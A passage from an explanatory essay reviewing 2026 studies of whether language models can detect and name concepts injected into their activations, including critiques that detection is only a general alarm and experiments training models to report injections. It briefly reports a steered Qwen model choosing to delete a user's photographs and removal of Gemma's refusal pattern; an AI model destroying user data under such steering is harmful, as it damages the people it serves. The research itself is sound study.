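Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads to a "yes" in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found features of the network, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond to particular kinds of disturbance, some to words about geology and others to interjections. Each has little effect, but together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to say "yes".

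When the researchers restored the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But the model could often still name the concept if they began its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought." This supports the idea that noticing an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of the network.

The gates seem to develop late in training. Before developers turned it into a chatbot, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Olmo is the only one of these models with a public checkpoint from every stage of training. Its false claims stopped after preference training, in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. Models can locate a disturbed sentence much earlier in training. The traces may therefore be available early,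 and models may only later learn to say "no" unless something is wrong.

Training can also make that habit too strong. When the researchers removed the pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A general readiness to say "yes" would have raised both by similar amounts. Training the model to deny having thoughts probably caused some of the original denials.

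Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar arrangement in three smaller models. Each model had to say at which of ten positions in the text the researchers had injected a concept, or answer "none". A group of 32 attention heads, the units within each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two later heads helped determine which position. The researchers then gave the 32 heads the activity they had during an injection at one position, and gave the later heads the activity they had during an injection at another. The model usually reported the position that matched the later heads' activity. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, but these figures cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

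Language models do not always report alterations to their internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. When one altered and one unaltered trial were paired at random, the models' reports correctly identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, while chance would give 50%. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a probe reading the same activations was right 75% and 96% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues got better results from models of similar size, but they disturbed every layer at once, while Ferrara altered one part of the network at a time.

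One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial but stated less confidence in it after an alteration. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials 65% of the time. As with Llama's "yes" and "no", a researcher who looked only at the answer would have missed what the model could express in another way.

### Introspection or a general alarm

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the strongest case against these claims. They argue that passing a test of introspection must require a model to access its internal states, so that reading the input is not enough. They say the test must also require the model to represent those states as its own, and not merely be affected by them.

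They first examined a test by Li Ji-An and colleagues that seems to meet the first condition. These researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations while it reads them, show the model examples with their group labels, and ask it to label new sentences. Since the labels come from its activations, a correct answer might seem to require knowledge of those activations.

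But the sentences describe right or wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her, and the groups can follow that difference, so a model could label the sentences correctly by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues tested this by scrambling the labels they used to choose which aspect of the activations would define the groups. The new groups still reflected the activations but no longer matched any obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy dropped to little better than always choosing the more common label. In another version of the test, simple classifiers that were given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the model or better. They also matched the models on a test by other researchers of whether models can identify which of their two conflicting beliefs is stronger.

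Concept injection does meet the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues objected instead that, in Lindsey's experiment, a model that detects anything unusual would give the same answers as one that detects tampering. To distinguish the two, they added trials with an odd prompt and no injection, in which they told the model that it was obsessed with, say, bread and that everything it wanted to say related to bread.

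| Trial | Answer from a detector of tampering | Answer from a detector of anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no injection | No | No |
| Ordinary prompt, injection | Yes | Yes |
| Odd prompt, no injection | No | Yes |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude on the first two kinds of trial, but they also often reported an injected thought after the odd prompt. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that the text had been manipulated, Llama still tended to report an injected thought, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

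These results are good evidence that the models did not know someone had tampered with their activations, but they do not show that the models failed to notice their own states. A person can correctly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether wine or the motion of a boat is the cause. An odd prompt also changes a model's activations, so "something unusual is happening in me" could be true on both kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not be able to identify the source of a disturbance. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's experiment is not enough to show introspection. They could not run their version on Lindsey's models because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations.

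Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. It meets Lindsey's criteria, they say, if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report does more than put it into words. In their own experiment and in those that used sentences, the wording gave no clue to the right answer, so an oddity in the text could not have helped the model.

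But these replies do not meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become too large. It would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nobody would say it had any idea of its own states. The gates in Gemma are more elaborate, since they respond to many kinds of disturbance, not just size, but they could still be this sort of alarm. Singh and colleagues regard the work on Gemma's mechanism as a first step towards the right kind of evidence, which would have to show a process that represents the model's other states and that researchers can disable without disabling those states. The argument is again partly about what to call introspection, but it is fairly clear that these models sometimes have private information that something in them is unusual, and that they are poor at identifying what it is or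 where it came from.

### Training models to introspect

Researchers can also train a model to report changes they have made to its internal states. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 1B, on many sets of ten sentences, telling it which sentence in each set had an injection. Its average accuracy across layers and injection strengths rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The training worked far better with patterns for real concepts than with random ones.

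The researchers also report that the skill carried over to a task the model had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger. After the most successful version of the training, its average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only just above the 50% expected from guessing. At the best combination of layer and strength it was always right, so it had learned something more general, but only for some injections.

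Macar and colleagues left Gemma's settings alone and trained one fixed pattern, which they added to its activations on every trial. On concepts not used in training, Gemma's detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, and the rate at which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 55, with no false alarms. Because the pattern was always the same, it couldn't carry any information about which concept the researchers had injected, so it must have helped Gemma use information the model already had.

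Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect injections. Their best results on new concepts were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming, again with no false alarms, according to Macar and colleagues. But in a later paper, Ferrara notes that the skill transferred only to concepts whose patterns were close to those in the training. Ferrara also trained models to name some injected emotions and topics, then injected others. The models usually answered that nothing had happened or named a similar state from their training.

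Ferrara's trained models rarely detected internal changes they had not been trained to name, whereas a person who has learned the word "dizzy" can also notice a strange feeling she has no word for. Training had connected particular patterns to particular words, much as training a probe does, without giving the models a general ability to detect changes in their internal states.

### Detection and experience

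In Lindsey's experiment, Claude often did more than say "yes" and name a concept. It described one injected thought as overly intense and said that another felt like a gentle intrusion. Lindsey could confirm that Claude had detected something and named the right concept, but not that these descriptions were accurate. They may have come from human writing about intrusive thoughts, and Lindsey does not claim that they show experience.

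Detecting a change does not require experience. A smoke alarm detects smoke and an engine's computer detects engine faults, but no one supposes that either feels anything. Lederman and Mahowald point out, however, that introspection matters more on one theory of consciousness, the higher-order thought theory associated with the philosopher David Rosenthal. On this theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. For example, a person consciously sees red if she sees red and also thinks, normally without noticing the thought, that she is seeing red. If introspective access consists of such thoughts, a model that has it might be conscious.

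Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether their results are of the right kind, but there is reason to doubt that they are. To make a thought about bread conscious, a model would need to represent itself as thinking about bread. Their evidence suggests that the model represents, at most, that something is unusual. A simple alarm would not represent even that, so Singh and colleagues' second condition matters here. People who reject the theory have even less reason to infer experience from detection.

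Failing to detect a state is weak evidence that the state is absent. A newborn cannot report pain, but few people conclude that she feels none. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) studied a possible case of this kind in language models. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a pattern in several models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this pattern while models worked on ordinary tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed.

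Qwen2.5 32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with an injected pattern, yet the pattern affected what it did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time under the pain pattern and at most 29% of the time under a pattern for sadness. A probe could distinguish the two patterns almost perfectly as the model began its report. Leaving the pattern on during the question made little difference at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used.

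At a higher strength, an outside reader detected the pain pattern more often than the altered models did. An unaltered Qwen model read the answers written under the pattern as if somebody else had written them, and judged 15% to 79% of them to express pain, depending on the version. The altered models attributed pain to themselves less than 4% of the time.

A model's statement that it feels nothing may not rule out a state that affects its behaviour. But these models may have been right to leave out the word "pain". When Ferrara added the pattern to Llama and had it complete sentences beginning "I feel", it increasingly wrote that it was guilty, stupid or worthless, and it never used a word for physical pain. The unaltered Qwen models often took the answers to express sadness rather than pain. The pattern separates descriptions of pain from other descriptions, but that does not show that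 it is pain when researchers add it to a model working on something else.

Training can change what a model reports about its internal state, but the reports don't establish what that state is. Ferrara tested a version of Qwen 7B that other researchers had trained to stop denying that it has feelings. When asked one form of the question, it reported a pattern with no emotional character more than 90% of the time, even when Ferrara had injected nothing. Ferrara also trained models to name the injected state, and they then reported pain correctly on every new task. The text was identical in every condition, so these reports depended on the models' activations. But the models said "pain" because Ferrara's training examples used that word for the pattern, and they would presumably have learned to say "joy" just as reliably if the examples had used that word instead.
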